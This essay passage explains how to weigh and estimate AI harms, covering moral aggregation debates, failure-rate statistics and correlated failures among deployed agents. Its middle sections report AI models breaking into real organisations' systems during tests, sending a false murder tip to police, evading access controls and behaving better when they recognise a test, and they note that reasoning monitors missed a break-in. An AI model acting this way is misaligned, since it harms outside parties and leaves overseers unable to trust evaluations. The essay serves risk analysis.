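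Parfit thought the lone torturer acted wrongly, but in 1984 he preferred the appeal to the group because it was less controversial. By 1988 he had abandoned that appeal. In his draft he imagined that lightning, rather than other torturers, had already turned the machines halfway up. Pressing the button would have the same effect, so he concluded that the moral objection was the same too. His later view fits a sum better because it gives every small contribution some weight of its own.

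But in the torturers case, the small contributions fall on the same people, who all end up in severe pain. The case therefore does not show that taking $125 from everyone is as bad as destroying a city. Because small harms to the same person can accumulate, an analyst should add up each person's losses before calling any of them minor. If eighty AI failures each cost everyone $125, each person would lose $10,000.

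### Adding losses to different people

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon thinks that small losses to different people cannot combine to outweigh a great loss to one person. In his example, equipment in a television station's transmitter room has fallen on a man called Jones, crushing his hand and giving him extremely painful shocks. His rescuers would have to turn off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, during a World Cup match that many people are watching and that has an hour left to run. Scanlon says they should rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching. (The case does not persuade everyone. Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, a blog post from that year's tournament, thought that it failed as an appeal to common moral convictions.)

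Scanlon reasons that people have to be able to justify their actions to each individual. Leaving Jones there gives him a serious complaint, while interrupting the match gives each viewer only a small one. No one experiences the viewers' combined disappointment, so adding it up gives no one a stronger complaint. Scanlon does let numbers break ties between equal burdens, and he suggests that they may also count when one burden is not much smaller than another.

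Parfit, in *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism*, replied with a medical case. Jack and a million other people will all die at 30. Doctors can enable either Jack alone to live to 70 or all of them to live to 35. No other person's five extra years are worth as much as Jack's forty, so Scanlon's restriction favours treating Jack. Parfit thought this was clearly wrong, because the other treatment would give people five million more years of life and share them more fairly. He thought simple adding goes wrong because it ignores how benefits and burdens are distributed, and that Scanlon had misdiagnosed this as a mistake about numbers. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist theories and interpersonal aggregation*, makes the related point that views that consider people only one at a time struggle to explain why we should save several lives rather than one.

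If Scanlon is right, the trillion dollars in the first column of the table has no moral weight as a total, and we should look instead at the bottom row, where a loss of $125 cannot outweigh even one death. The total could still be a correct accounting figure that an insurer or a finance ministry might need.

In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross (1997) defends adding harms together. He asks us to accept that one death is less bad than some large number of mutilations, which are less bad than some larger number of lesser injuries, and so on down to broken ankles, sprained ankles and mild headaches. If "better than" is transitive (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C), one death is less bad than some enormous number of headaches. Anyone who rejects the first step would have to say that a single death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the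 universe.

Norcross also argues that most people already accept trades of this kind. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would save many lives, yet few people think the country is obliged to have one, even though the benefit of higher limits is mostly convenience. He doesn't think it matters that no one can tell which deaths a higher limit caused, since a governor who bombs a city to kill its few remaining survivors is still to blame even if nobody knows who they were. One could also object that drivers choose to take the risk, but many of the people who die on the roads or from air pollution are children or others who made no such choice. *Great harms from small benefits grow* (Norcross, 1998) reaches the same conclusion more briefly. One death is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of dying, since that would kill five people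 on average, and running such a risk is better than having a bad headache for a day.

The weakest step in the long argument is the move from neighbouring harms to distant ones. Someone can accept that sprained ankles count against a broken ankle, and headaches against a sprained ankle, and still deny that headaches count against a death. Norcross replies that this means giving up transitivity, which can leave us with no best option. He imagines a runaway trolley that will cause one death, a million broken legs or ten billion headaches, depending on which track it takes. If the death is better than the broken legs, the broken legs are better than the headaches, and the headaches are better than the death, then each track is worse than one of the others.

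If Norcross is right, enough people losing $125 each would be as bad as a destroyed city. But the number of people required does not follow from his argument. The figure of 8 billion came from pricing deaths by what Americans will pay to avoid small risks, and someone could accept all of Norcross's reasoning and still think that price far too low.

### Counting only harms that are serious enough

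Many people want to add harms in some cases and not in others. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, starts from two common judgements. We should save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death, but we should save one person from death rather than any number from a very minor harm. His principle, which he calls Aggregate Relevant Claims, is a form of limited aggregation. As *On Limited Aggregation* sets it out, it works like this:

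1. Everyone with something at stake has a claim to help.
2. Claims compete if it is impossible to satisfy them all.
3. A claim is stronger if the person would gain more from help, or would be worse off without it.
4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it.
5. We should choose the option that satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims, taking their strength into account.

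On this view, the $125 losses don't belong in a comparison with the city because they are too small to count against a death. They might still count against a loss of $1,000.

The philosopher Joe Horton objects that views like this lead to bizarre reversals. Suppose losing a leg is serious enough to count against a death, and losing a finger is serious enough to count against losing a leg, but even losing two fingers is too minor to count against a death. We can save one person's life or save 1,000 people's legs, and the principle implies that we should save the legs. Now suppose that choosing the life would also save one finger for each of a million people, and choosing the legs would also save two fingers for each of two million people. The million people's fingers count because they are weighed against legs, but the two million people's fingers don't because they are weighed against a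 death. The principle may now imply that we should save the life, even though we improved the other option by more.

Limited aggregation can avoid this result by changing which claims count as relevant, but Horton argues that it then faces another problem. Two options that each win a separate comparison can lose when they are combined and compared with the two losing options together. Horton calls this a "fatal dilemma" for limited aggregation. Hart, in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, describes both problems and argues that such views can survive them.

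Under limited aggregation, whether a small loss belongs in the sum depends on what the reader wants to compare it with, which an analyst publishing a total cannot know in advance. The solution is to publish the distribution beside the total, showing how many people lost less than $1,000, how many lost more, how many died, and the largest loss to any one person. Readers who agree with Norcross can add all the rows, those who agree with Scanlon can look at the worst one, and those who agree with Voorhoeve can leave out the rows too minor for their comparison. Parfit also thought that people who are worse off have stronger claims, so it helps to record how well off the victims were beforehand.

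In the running example, 2,000 companies lost $5 million each and 198,000 lost nothing. If every company had lost $50,000 instead, the total would still have been $10 billion, but far fewer would have gone bankrupt.

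## Estimating how often each deployment does harm

The running example assumes that 1% of purchasing agents go wrong each year. For a real system, an analyst has to estimate that rate by dividing the number of harms by the number of uses, but most published evidence about AI failures includes only one of those numbers.

### From reports to a rate

Suppose that a public register contains 50 reports of failures by purchasing agents last year. Dividing by 200,000 deployments gives a rate of 0.025%, a fortieth of the true rate, because most companies did not report their failures. To estimate how many failures the register misses, the analyst could pick 1,000 companies at random and inspect their records. If ten had a failure, the rate is about 1%, though with a sample of this size it could be anywhere from roughly 0.5% to 1.8%. The expected loss would then be between $5 billion and $18 billion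 a year.

The sample also makes the register more useful. If 50 reports correspond to about 2,000 failures, companies report about one failure in 40. If the register received 60 reports the next year, the analyst could estimate 2,400 failures, but only if companies were still reporting the same share. A news story about purchasing agents could lead companies to file ten more reports even if the number of failures hadn't changed.

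A rate also needs a unit of use. If each agent makes 10,000 purchases a year, a failure rate of 1% per agent per year equals one failure per million purchases. hugobowne's *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarises Anthropic's monitoring of its model Claude Mythos Preview, which circumvented restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions. A completion is one output from the model, and an agent may need a hundred of them to finish a task. The share of tasks in which the model circumvents restrictions could therefore be close to 1%.

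Evidence about AI failures comes mainly from four kinds of source.

| Source | Harms it records | Number of uses | Main biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident databases | Those that someone noticed and made public | Usually unknown | Unnoticed and unremarkable failures are missing, and one event can appear twice |
| Sampled user conversations | Signs of trouble in ordinary use | Known to the developer | Software makes mistakes when it labels conversations, and the outcome is mostly invisible |
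| Evaluation runs | Failures in tests | Known to the tester | Testers choose hard tasks and often switch safeguards off, and the model may recognise a test |
| Developers' disclosures | Those that a company found and decided to publish | Sometimes known | Companies that search harder find more |

Incident databases can show that a type of failure happens and give a minimum count, but they are a poor basis for comparing systems because the counts depend on how much each system was used or tested. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes 17 unsanctioned actions that the UK AI Security Institute recorded in its cybersecurity tests. Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 15 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. If the UK institute had tested Claude seven or eight times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, their rates would be about equal.

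### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) contains the best-known figures from user conversations. OpenAI estimated the percentage of weekly ChatGPT users who show possible signs of three kinds of trouble. The Decoder applied those percentages to about 800 million weekly users.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
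|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row, so we cannot add the rows to get a total number of people. We also cannot multiply by 52 to get a yearly figure. If the weekly rate stayed the same, the number of people in the second row over a year could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if the same people showed signs every week, to 62 million, if they were different people each week.

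OpenAI also gave shares of messages. For example, 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. These shares are lower than the shares of users because one such message in a week can be enough to include a user in the count. heise online's *ChatGPT* reported the 0.15% as a share of conversations, not users, and calculated 1.2 million conversations a week from 800 million users. If the average user had ten conversations a week, 0.15% of conversations would be 12 million.

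Software that looks for something rare produces many false alarms, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose that 0.1% of users, or 800,000 people, really show signs of suicidal planning, and that the software flags 90% of them but also wrongly flags 6 in every 10,000 other users. It would then flag about 1.2 million people, 720,000 correctly and 480,000 incorrectly. Even a detector this accurate would be wrong in 40% of the cases it flagged.

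Even a perfect detector would measure prevalence, meaning how common a condition is among users, and not how often ChatGPT causes harm. Many of these people were probably suicidal before they opened the app, and ChatGPT may have helped some of them. An analyst who wanted to count harm would also need to know:

- how many of these people received a bad response
- how many of those people came to harm
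- how many of them would have come to harm anyway.

On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the updated GPT-5 responded as OpenAI wanted 91% of the time. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to produce bad responses, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. Multiplying 1.2 million people by the 9% failure rate, which gives 108,000, is therefore not a sound estimate of how many receive bad responses in ordinary use. For ordinary use, OpenAI reports only that the rate of responses that break its guidelines fell by an estimated 65%, which could be a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%.

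The 1.2 million isn't an upper limit on harm either, because ChatGPT could also harm people who show no signs of distress that the software can detect.

### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used software to rate 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, or lead them to make judgements or take actions that don't reflect their own values. In one pattern, users repeatedly asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner and appeared to send its answers word for word.

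The most common severe problem, a serious risk of distorting the user's beliefs about reality, occurred in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. About 1 in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, which the researchers treat as a risk factor for disempowerment rather than a harm in itself. They calculate that at 100 million conversations a day, these rates would mean about 76,000 conversations with a serious risk of distorting beliefs and 300,000 with signs of a severely vulnerable user. This calculation assumes that people who use other chatbots have similar conversations to people who use Claude.

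These rates also measure potential harm, since the researchers usually could not see what users went on to believe or do. They did find some actual harm. Some users acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and others regretted sending messages it had drafted. But the researchers could study only one conversation at a time, so they could have missed a false belief that grew slowly over many conversations.

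The results also suggest that user complaints are a poor guide to this kind of harm. Among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share of rated conversations with this potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear, partly because the kinds of people giving ratings may have changed.

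### Break-ins during Anthropic's tests

An evaluation has an exact number of runs, but deciding which ones to count can still be hard. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, to check whether it had done anything similar (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In six of them, Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. It had been asked to attack a fictional target and told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. In four of the six runs, Claude attacked the same company, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

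Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. But the first search had missed some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident among them, which brought the total to seven runs. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including records of training and of many tests unrelated to hacking. According to Anthropic (2026), Claude reviewed the 9.2 million of these that a first scan had flagged for signs of internet access. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

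Seven runs out of 481 million is about one in 69 million. The apparent rate fell by a factor of almost 3,000, even though the number of known break-ins rose. The lower rate includes a huge number of runs in which Claude had no reason to attack anything. The higher rate comes from tests in which Claude was told to hack and ran without the safeguards on Anthropic's released products. A company can't use either rate to estimate how often a purchasing agent built on Claude would break into a supplier's computers.

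### Lesser incidents and late discoveries

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on 9 October 2026, covers less serious cases. According to @IT's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026), a Japanese technology news article, Anthropic found them through a review that began in July with cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be offline. Anthropic then extended the review to tests that use live websites, its employees' use of Claude and training environments with internet access.

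The report describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude: exploiting basic software flaws, submitting forms on real websites, getting around fees or access controls, and using link shorteners to avoid limits on its web tools. In one case described in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, a university's public analysis tool returned an error, so Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in the university's server and ran its calculations there. In another, Claude Haiku 4.5 invented a tip about an unsolved murder and sent it to the Philadelphia police.

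Press accounts give few counts and no total number of runs, so they can't be used to calculate a rate. For example, The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, a Russian report that cites Bloomberg, reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a form on the US State Department's website. Those applications could have come from 20 attempts or 20 million, so the count doesn't show how likely the next agent is to submit one.

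Misbehaviour also doesn't always cause harm. Anthropic said that these cases had minimal real-world impact, and the police website marked the false tip as spam before any investigator saw it. The tip would add almost nothing to an estimate of losses, but it would count in full in a study of how often agents exceed their instructions.

Anthropic often took months to discover what its models had done.

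| Event | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August 2026 | About seven months |
| Earliest of the three incidents disclosed in July | April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | About three months |
| False murder tip by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 72 days |

An incident database that depended on victims' reports would have contained none of these cases. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations in its first report, and neither had detected the break-in. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, the police learned of the tip on 7 October, which was 81 days after Claude sent it.

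Delays also make recent figures look too low. If every company in the running example took three months to discover a failure, an analyst counting on 31 December would find only the 1,500 failures from January to September and estimate a rate of 0.75%.

How many incidents a company discloses depends partly on how hard it searches for them. OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). Comparing that number with Anthropic's would be weak evidence of whose models are safer, since a company that never searched its transcripts might have nothing to disclose. Disclosures also depend on reporting rules. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* reports that on 9 October US officials began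 requiring AI companies to notify the parties that such incidents affect. This requirement could increase disclosures even if models behave no worse.

### What a clean record allows

Many tests find no failures, but the true rate may still be above zero. If n independent trials produce no failures, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

To see where the 3 comes from, let p be the probability that any one trial fails. The chance that all n trials succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

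(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

Finding no failures in 10,000 trials is therefore consistent with a failure rate of 0.03%, which would mean 300,000 failures in a billion uses. The real rate could be much lower. The 95% confidence level means that if the rate were above 0.03%, a test of this size would find no failures less than 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 5% chance that the rate is above 0.03%, because that chance also depends on what other evidence we have.

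Suppose the developer in the running example tests its agent on 10,000 simulated purchases, a year's work for one agent, and nothing goes wrong. A failure rate of 0.03% per purchase would still be plausible, and across the 2 billion purchases that all the agents make each year, that would mean 600,000 failures. The actual rate in the example is only one failure per million purchases, so the agent would pass this test about 99% of the time, and the 200,000 agents would still lose $10 billion a year. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in a million, the developer would need 3 million simulated purchases without a failure.

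We cannot use the rule without the number of trials. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, said that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. The statement did not include the number of runs, so we cannot calculate a bound from it.

### When the bound fails

The rule of three assumes the tests resemble real use. Suppose a purchasing agent fails only when the product it needs is out of stock. If every simulated product is in stock, even 10 million purchases without a failure would reveal nothing about this problem. Search Engine Journal notes that many of the cases in Anthropic's October report began with unclear or impossible tasks, so the failure rate in real use will depend on how often customers set such tasks.

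Anthropic's later experiments show how much the measured rate of harm can depend on the task. Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise that Claude could solve only by going outside the permitted targets. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. In the original review, the rate was one run in 23,500. Anthropic designed the new exercise to provoke the behaviour, so it would be a mistake to multiply 80% by the number of Claude users.

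The trials also have to be independent, and repeated runs of one scenario are not independent evidence about other scenarios. Failures in real deployments can be linked too, which affects the total. Anthropic tested whether Claude Haiku 4.5 would commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a financial crime when given the opportunity, using variants of three basic scenarios. If we treat these as three random draws from all situations of this kind, a model that passed all three could still fail in up to 63% of such situations, however many times Anthropic ran each scenario.

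Testers must also notice the failures. If they catch only half, the upper bound doubles, so 10,000 apparently clean trials are consistent with a rate of up to 0.06%. The failures they miss may be the most worrying. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in. The model had written that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was taking place.

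A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose it recognises 9,000 of 10,000 tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 1,000 are informative, so the upper bound on its failure rate in use rises to 0.3%, or up to 3 million failures in a billion uses. If it recognises all 10,000, the tests set no bound.

Anthropic said it did not publish the full results of its blackmail and murder tests on Haiku 4.5 because the model often wrote that it was being tested (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic suspected that the model also recognised tests without saying so. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* later reported that Haiku 4.5 had a perfect score on Anthropic's test for this kind of misbehaviour, but that score is weak evidence of how it behaves in deployment if it recognised the test. Upstox reports that Claude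 Opus 4.6 generally followed safety expectations more closely when it suspected a test, although Anthropic did not think this was hiding important problems.

Thinking that a situation is a test can also make a model behave worse. In the 2026 break-ins, Claude often wrote that the systems it was attacking were part of a simulation. Anthropic at first accepted this explanation but later doubted it. When its researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, the model still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. In the simulated version of that incident, the two newer models took harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that nothing was real. They might have behaved better with a real target, so the simulation could overstate how often they do harm.

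## Calculating the total when failures share a cause

The expected loss in the running example is $10 billion a year whether the 200,000 purchasing agents fail separately or all at once. A shared cause does not affect this average, but it changes the chance of a year far worse than average.

### Expected losses add

Take two agents, each with a 1% chance of failing and losing $5 million.

| Outcome | Loss | Chance if they fail independently | Chance if they always fail together |
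|---|---|---|---|
| Neither fails | $0 | 98.01% | 99% |
| One fails | $5 million | 1.98% | 0% |
| Both fail | $10 million | 0.01% | 1% |

The expected loss is $100,000 whether the two agents fail independently or always fail together. For independent agents, it is 1.98% of $5 million (one fails) plus 0.01% of $10 million (both fail). For agents that always fail together, it is 1% of $10 million. But the chance of losing $10 million is a hundred times higher if they always fail together.

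The same holds for any number of agents. Let Xᵢ be 1 if agent i fails during the year and 0 if it doesn't, and let K be the number of failures among N agents. The average of a sum is always the sum of the averages, so

E[K] = E[X₁] + E[X₂] + … + E[X_N] = Np

This step doesn't require the agents to be independent. In the running example, N is 200,000, p is 1% and each failure costs $5 million, so the average total is $10 billion even if the agents share causes of failure. The calculation does assume that the cost per failure stays the same however many agents fail, which is wrong if harm grows faster than the number of failures.

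### The variance of the number of failures

Variance measures how far a quantity tends to be from its average. Its square root, the standard deviation, is in the same units as the quantity itself. For one agent, Xᵢ is either 0 or 1, so Xᵢ² equals Xᵢ and the variance is p − p², or p(1 − p).

For two agents we also need their covariance, which is the chance that both fail minus p², the chance if they were independent. Dividing the covariance by p(1 − p) gives the correlation, r. It is 0 for independent agents and 1 for agents that always fail together. Rearranging gives a formula that Fontana, Luciano and Semeraro (2019), in *Model Risk in Credit Risk*, use for loans that default together:

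P(both fail) = p² + r·p(1 − p)

If p is 1% and r is 0.05, the chance that both agents fail is 0.0595%, about six times what it would be if they were independent. So if one agent fails, any other agent has about a 6% chance of failing in the same year, instead of 1%.

The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and all the covariances. There are N variances of p(1 − p) each. There are also N(N − 1) covariances of r·p(1 − p) each, because each agent pairs with N − 1 others and the sum includes each pair in both orders. Therefore

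Var(K) = Np(1 − p) + N(N − 1)·r·p(1 − p) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

If the purchasing agents fail independently, r is 0 and the variance is 1,980. The standard deviation is then about 44.5 failures, or $0.22 billion, so nearly every year's loss falls between $9.3 billion and $10.7 billion.

If r is 0.05, the bracket is about 10,000 and the standard deviation is a hundred times larger, at about $22 billion. A correlation this small has such a large effect because the sum contains only 200,000 variances but almost 40 billion covariances. The standard deviation is more than twice the expected loss. Since a loss can't fall below zero, the distribution has to be lopsided, with many years below $10 billion and a few far above it.

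Agents could in principle offset one another, with some less likely to fail when others do. But Fontana and colleagues show that if Np is a whole number, the lowest correlation that all pairs can share is −1/(N − 1), which is −0.000005 here. At that correlation, exactly 2,000 agents fail every year, so offsetting could at most remove the $0.22 billion of ordinary variation.

### Why more agents do not dilute a shared cause

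An insurer usually expects the average loss per customer to become more predictable as the number of customers grows. Dividing K by N gives the share of agents that fail, and its variance has two parts:

Var(K/N) = p(1 − p)[(1 − r)/N + r]

The part divided by N shrinks as agents are added, and the other part, r, stays the same. The table shows the standard deviation of the average loss per company.

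| Number of agents | If r = 0 | If r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $497,000 | $497,000 |
| 100 | $49,700 | $121,000 |
| 10,000 | $4,970 | $111,000 |
| 200,000 | $1,110 | $111,000 |

With r at 0.05, 10,000 agents and 200,000 agents both spread risk only about as well as 20 independent agents would, because N/[1 + (N − 1)r] approaches 1/r as N grows. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) derives the same split for AI trading agents, dividing variance into a part that shrinks as agents are added and a part that remains. In its tests of seven models, the part that remained was about half of a single model's variance.

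A similar result holds for tail risk. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Nagaraj and Lee, two economists in the US Federal Reserve system, measure it by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst years, such as the worst 1%. They prove that as the number of agents grows, independent losses average out, but if the agents share a possible shock, the expected shortfall per agent stays above the expected loss.

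To apply their formula to the purchasing agents, suppose each agent's 1% annual chance of failing consists of a 0.1% chance of an event that makes every agent fail and a 0.9% chance of failing separately. The expected loss is still about $10 billion. The shared event occurs in one in ten of the worst 1% of years, so across those years it adds an average of $100 billion to the $9 billion from separate failures. The expected shortfall is therefore about $109 billion, compared with only about $10.6 billion if all the failures were independent.

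Nagaraj and Lee's proof assumes that a shared shock exists, with a probability that does not fall as the fleet grows, and they describe their numbers as illustrative. The proof therefore shows what follows from a shared cause, but not how likely one is. They also conclude that monitoring and later detection cannot remove the shared part of the risk, and that only prevention or less dependence on one model can. This is convincing for sudden, irreversible harm. But if a flaw in the purchasing agents took weeks to affect everyone, the developer might notice the first thousand failures in time to switch off the rest.

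### One base model or four

Suppose all the agents run on one base model, which each year either works for everyone or fails for everyone. Then r is 1, and each year there is a 1% chance of losing $1 trillion and a 99% chance of losing nothing. The record would usually look excellent, because the chance of ten years without a failure is 90%.

If the agents are divided equally among four base models, the failure of any one model would cost $250 billion. Each model has a 1% chance of failing as a whole, independently of the others. The chance that none fails is 0.99⁴, or 96.1%, so the chance of losing at least $250 billion is 3.9%.

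| Arrangement | Expected loss | Standard deviation | Chance of losing at least $250 billion | Chance of losing $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | $10 billion | $0.22 billion | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| Four base models | $10 billion | $50 billion | 3.9% | 1 in 100 million |
| One base model | $10 billion | $99 billion | 1% | 1% |

Using four base models instead of one makes a loss of $250 billion or more about four times as likely, but makes a loss of $1 trillion a million times less likely. A government that could absorb $250 billion but not $1 trillion should prefer four models.

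However, the figure of 1 in 100 million holds only if the four models share no cause of failure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of how to insure AI agents, lists several causes that could affect agents from many developers at once. They include universal jailbreaks, which are inputs that defeat the safeguards of many models, and flaws in the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. If 0.1 percentage points of each model's 1% chance of failure came from a cause that made all four fail together, the chance of losing $1 trillion would rise from 1 in 100 million to about 1 in 1,000. The chance of losing at least $250 billion would fall only slightly, from 3.9% to about 3.6%.

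The assumption that a base model fails for all its users or for none is also extreme. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the consequences of a common weakness depend on local safeguards and conditions. A company that requires a person to approve large payments might lose nothing from a flaw that costs its competitors $5 million each.

### Why the correlation does not determine the tail

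Knowing p and r is enough to calculate the standard deviation, but it does not tell us how likely a trillion-dollar loss is. One way to see this is to let the failure rate vary from year to year. Call this year's rate Q, and suppose that once Q is known, the agents fail independently. A bad software update or a new kind of fraud might raise Q for everyone. Palaisti (2026), in *Portfolio-Size Constraints on Default Correlation*, gives the variance of the number of failures in such a model:

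Var(K) = Np(1 − p) + N(N − 1)·Var(Q)

where p is the average of Q. Comparing this with the earlier formula shows that r = Var(Q)/[p(1 − p)]. The correlation therefore determines how much the yearly rate varies, but many different patterns of good and bad years have the same variance. Here are three of them, all with p = 1% and r = 0.05. The losses ignore the small random variation within each year.

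| Pattern | Chance of a bad year | Loss in a bad year | Loss in other years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent, moderate failures | 17% | $60 billion | $0 |
| Rare, large failures | 1% | $231 billion | $7.8 billion |
| Very rare, total failure | 0.05% | $1 trillion | $9.5 billion |

Each pattern has an expected loss of $10 billion and a standard deviation of $22 billion, but only total failure can produce a loss of $1 trillion, which it does about once in 2,000 years. An analyst therefore cannot calculate the chance of crossing Carlsmith's threshold from p and r alone, even with accurate measurements of both.

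Researchers who study loan defaults face the same problem. Mori, Kitsukawa and Hisakado, in *Moody's Correlated Binomial Default Distributions for Inhomogeneous Portfolios*, compared several models of 30 loans, each with a default probability p of 10% and a correlation r of 0.1. The models gave similar probabilities for the common outcomes but different probabilities for the worst ones. In all of them, one default raises another loan's chance of defaulting to 19%, because p and r determine that figure. As defaults accumulate, the chance that the next loan will default levels off at about 40% in one version and approaches 100% in others.

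*Correlation Structures of Correlated Binomial Models and Implied Default Distribution* compares three models with the default probabilities implied by market prices in August 2005. All three had the correct default rate (1.65%) and correlation (6.55%) but still fitted poorly. *Robust Bernoulli Mixture Models for Credit Portfolio Risk* (2024) found, in simulations of 1,000 loans, that how well a model captured loans defaulting together in the worst cases mattered more than uncertainty about its parameters.

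### The beta factor in nuclear safety

Nuclear engineers need to know how often backup equipment fails together with the equipment it backs up. Two pumps that each fail 1% of the time would both fail only 0.01% of the time if they were independent, but a flood or a maintenance mistake could disable both. One standard way to allow for this is the beta factor, which Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, attribute to Fleming. It splits each component's failure rate in two:

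total rate = independent rate + common-cause rate

β = common-cause rate / total rate

In this model, a common-cause event disables the whole group. The next table applies the model to the purchasing agents, keeping each agent's total failure rate at 1% a year.

| β | Chance per year of losing $1 trillion | Loss in other years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | $9.9 billion |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | $9 billion |
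| 30% | 1 in 333 | $7 billion |
| 100% | 1 in 100 | $0 |

The earlier example of a very rare total failure, with r = 0.05, is a beta-factor model with β at about 5%. A higher β makes ordinary years look better because more of the risk comes from a disaster that has probably not happened yet.

Lagos and Ávila give a typical β of 1% to 10% for well-designed backup equipment, and higher values for components that share an environment, design or maintenance. Engineers can also estimate β by grading a system's features. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) describes a method for digital controls in nuclear plants in which analysts grade eight features from A to E, add up the scores and divide by 51,000. The resulting β ranges from 0.1% for the best grades to 30% for the worst.

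We have little reason to use any of these numbers for AI agents. Engineers deliberately keep backup pumps apart, whereas agents on one base model share almost their whole design. However, 200,000 companies give their agents different tasks, data and permissions, so a flaw in the shared design may affect only some agents.

That possibility is a problem for the beta factor, which treats a shared cause as disabling every agent. In the year described earlier, investigators traced 200 of 2,000 failures, or 10%, to one flaw. An analyst who put β = 10% into the table would predict a loss of $1 trillion about once in 1,000 years. But the flaw caused a loss of $1 billion, and the record contains no evidence that a flaw can disable all 200,000 agents.

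Lagos and Ávila show how much this assumption matters. They set six models of a 30-part system to the same β for any two parts. With β at 50%, the average number of parts that failed together at the first failure ranged from 1.94 to 15. A higher average doesn't mean that the whole system is more likely to fail at once. In the model with an average of 15, each part has a 50% chance of failing in each shock, so the chance that a shock disables all 30 is about one in a billion. The model with an average of 1.94 is the beta-factor model, and about 3% of its first failures disable all 30 parts.

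US nuclear analysts now mostly use more detailed models. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains alpha factors, in which αₖ is the fraction of failure events that disable exactly k components. In one of its estimates for motor-driven pumps, α₂ is about 1.1% overall but 3.5% for failures with an environmental cause. For the year with the 200 linked failures, α₁ would be 1,800/1,801 and α₂₀₀ would be 1/1,801. Alpha factors describe the sizes of past events better than β does, but the analyst must still guess the chance of an event larger than any on record.

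Analysts must also decide which components to group together. Staff at the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, look for components with similar missions, manufacturers, maintenance and environments. Similarly, analysts might group purchasing agents that share a base model, instructions, update schedule and supplier database.

Even in the nuclear industry, data are scarce. Ma and colleagues report that common-cause events in the US database fell from 164 in 1997–2001 to 13 in 2017–2020, and that only two of the 13 disabled a whole group. This decline is good for safety but makes the factors harder to estimate. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) reports that analysts usually know a lot about how often a component fails and very little about how often several fail together. For AI agents, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*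 (2026) describes the evidence on correlated failures in deployed systems as limited.

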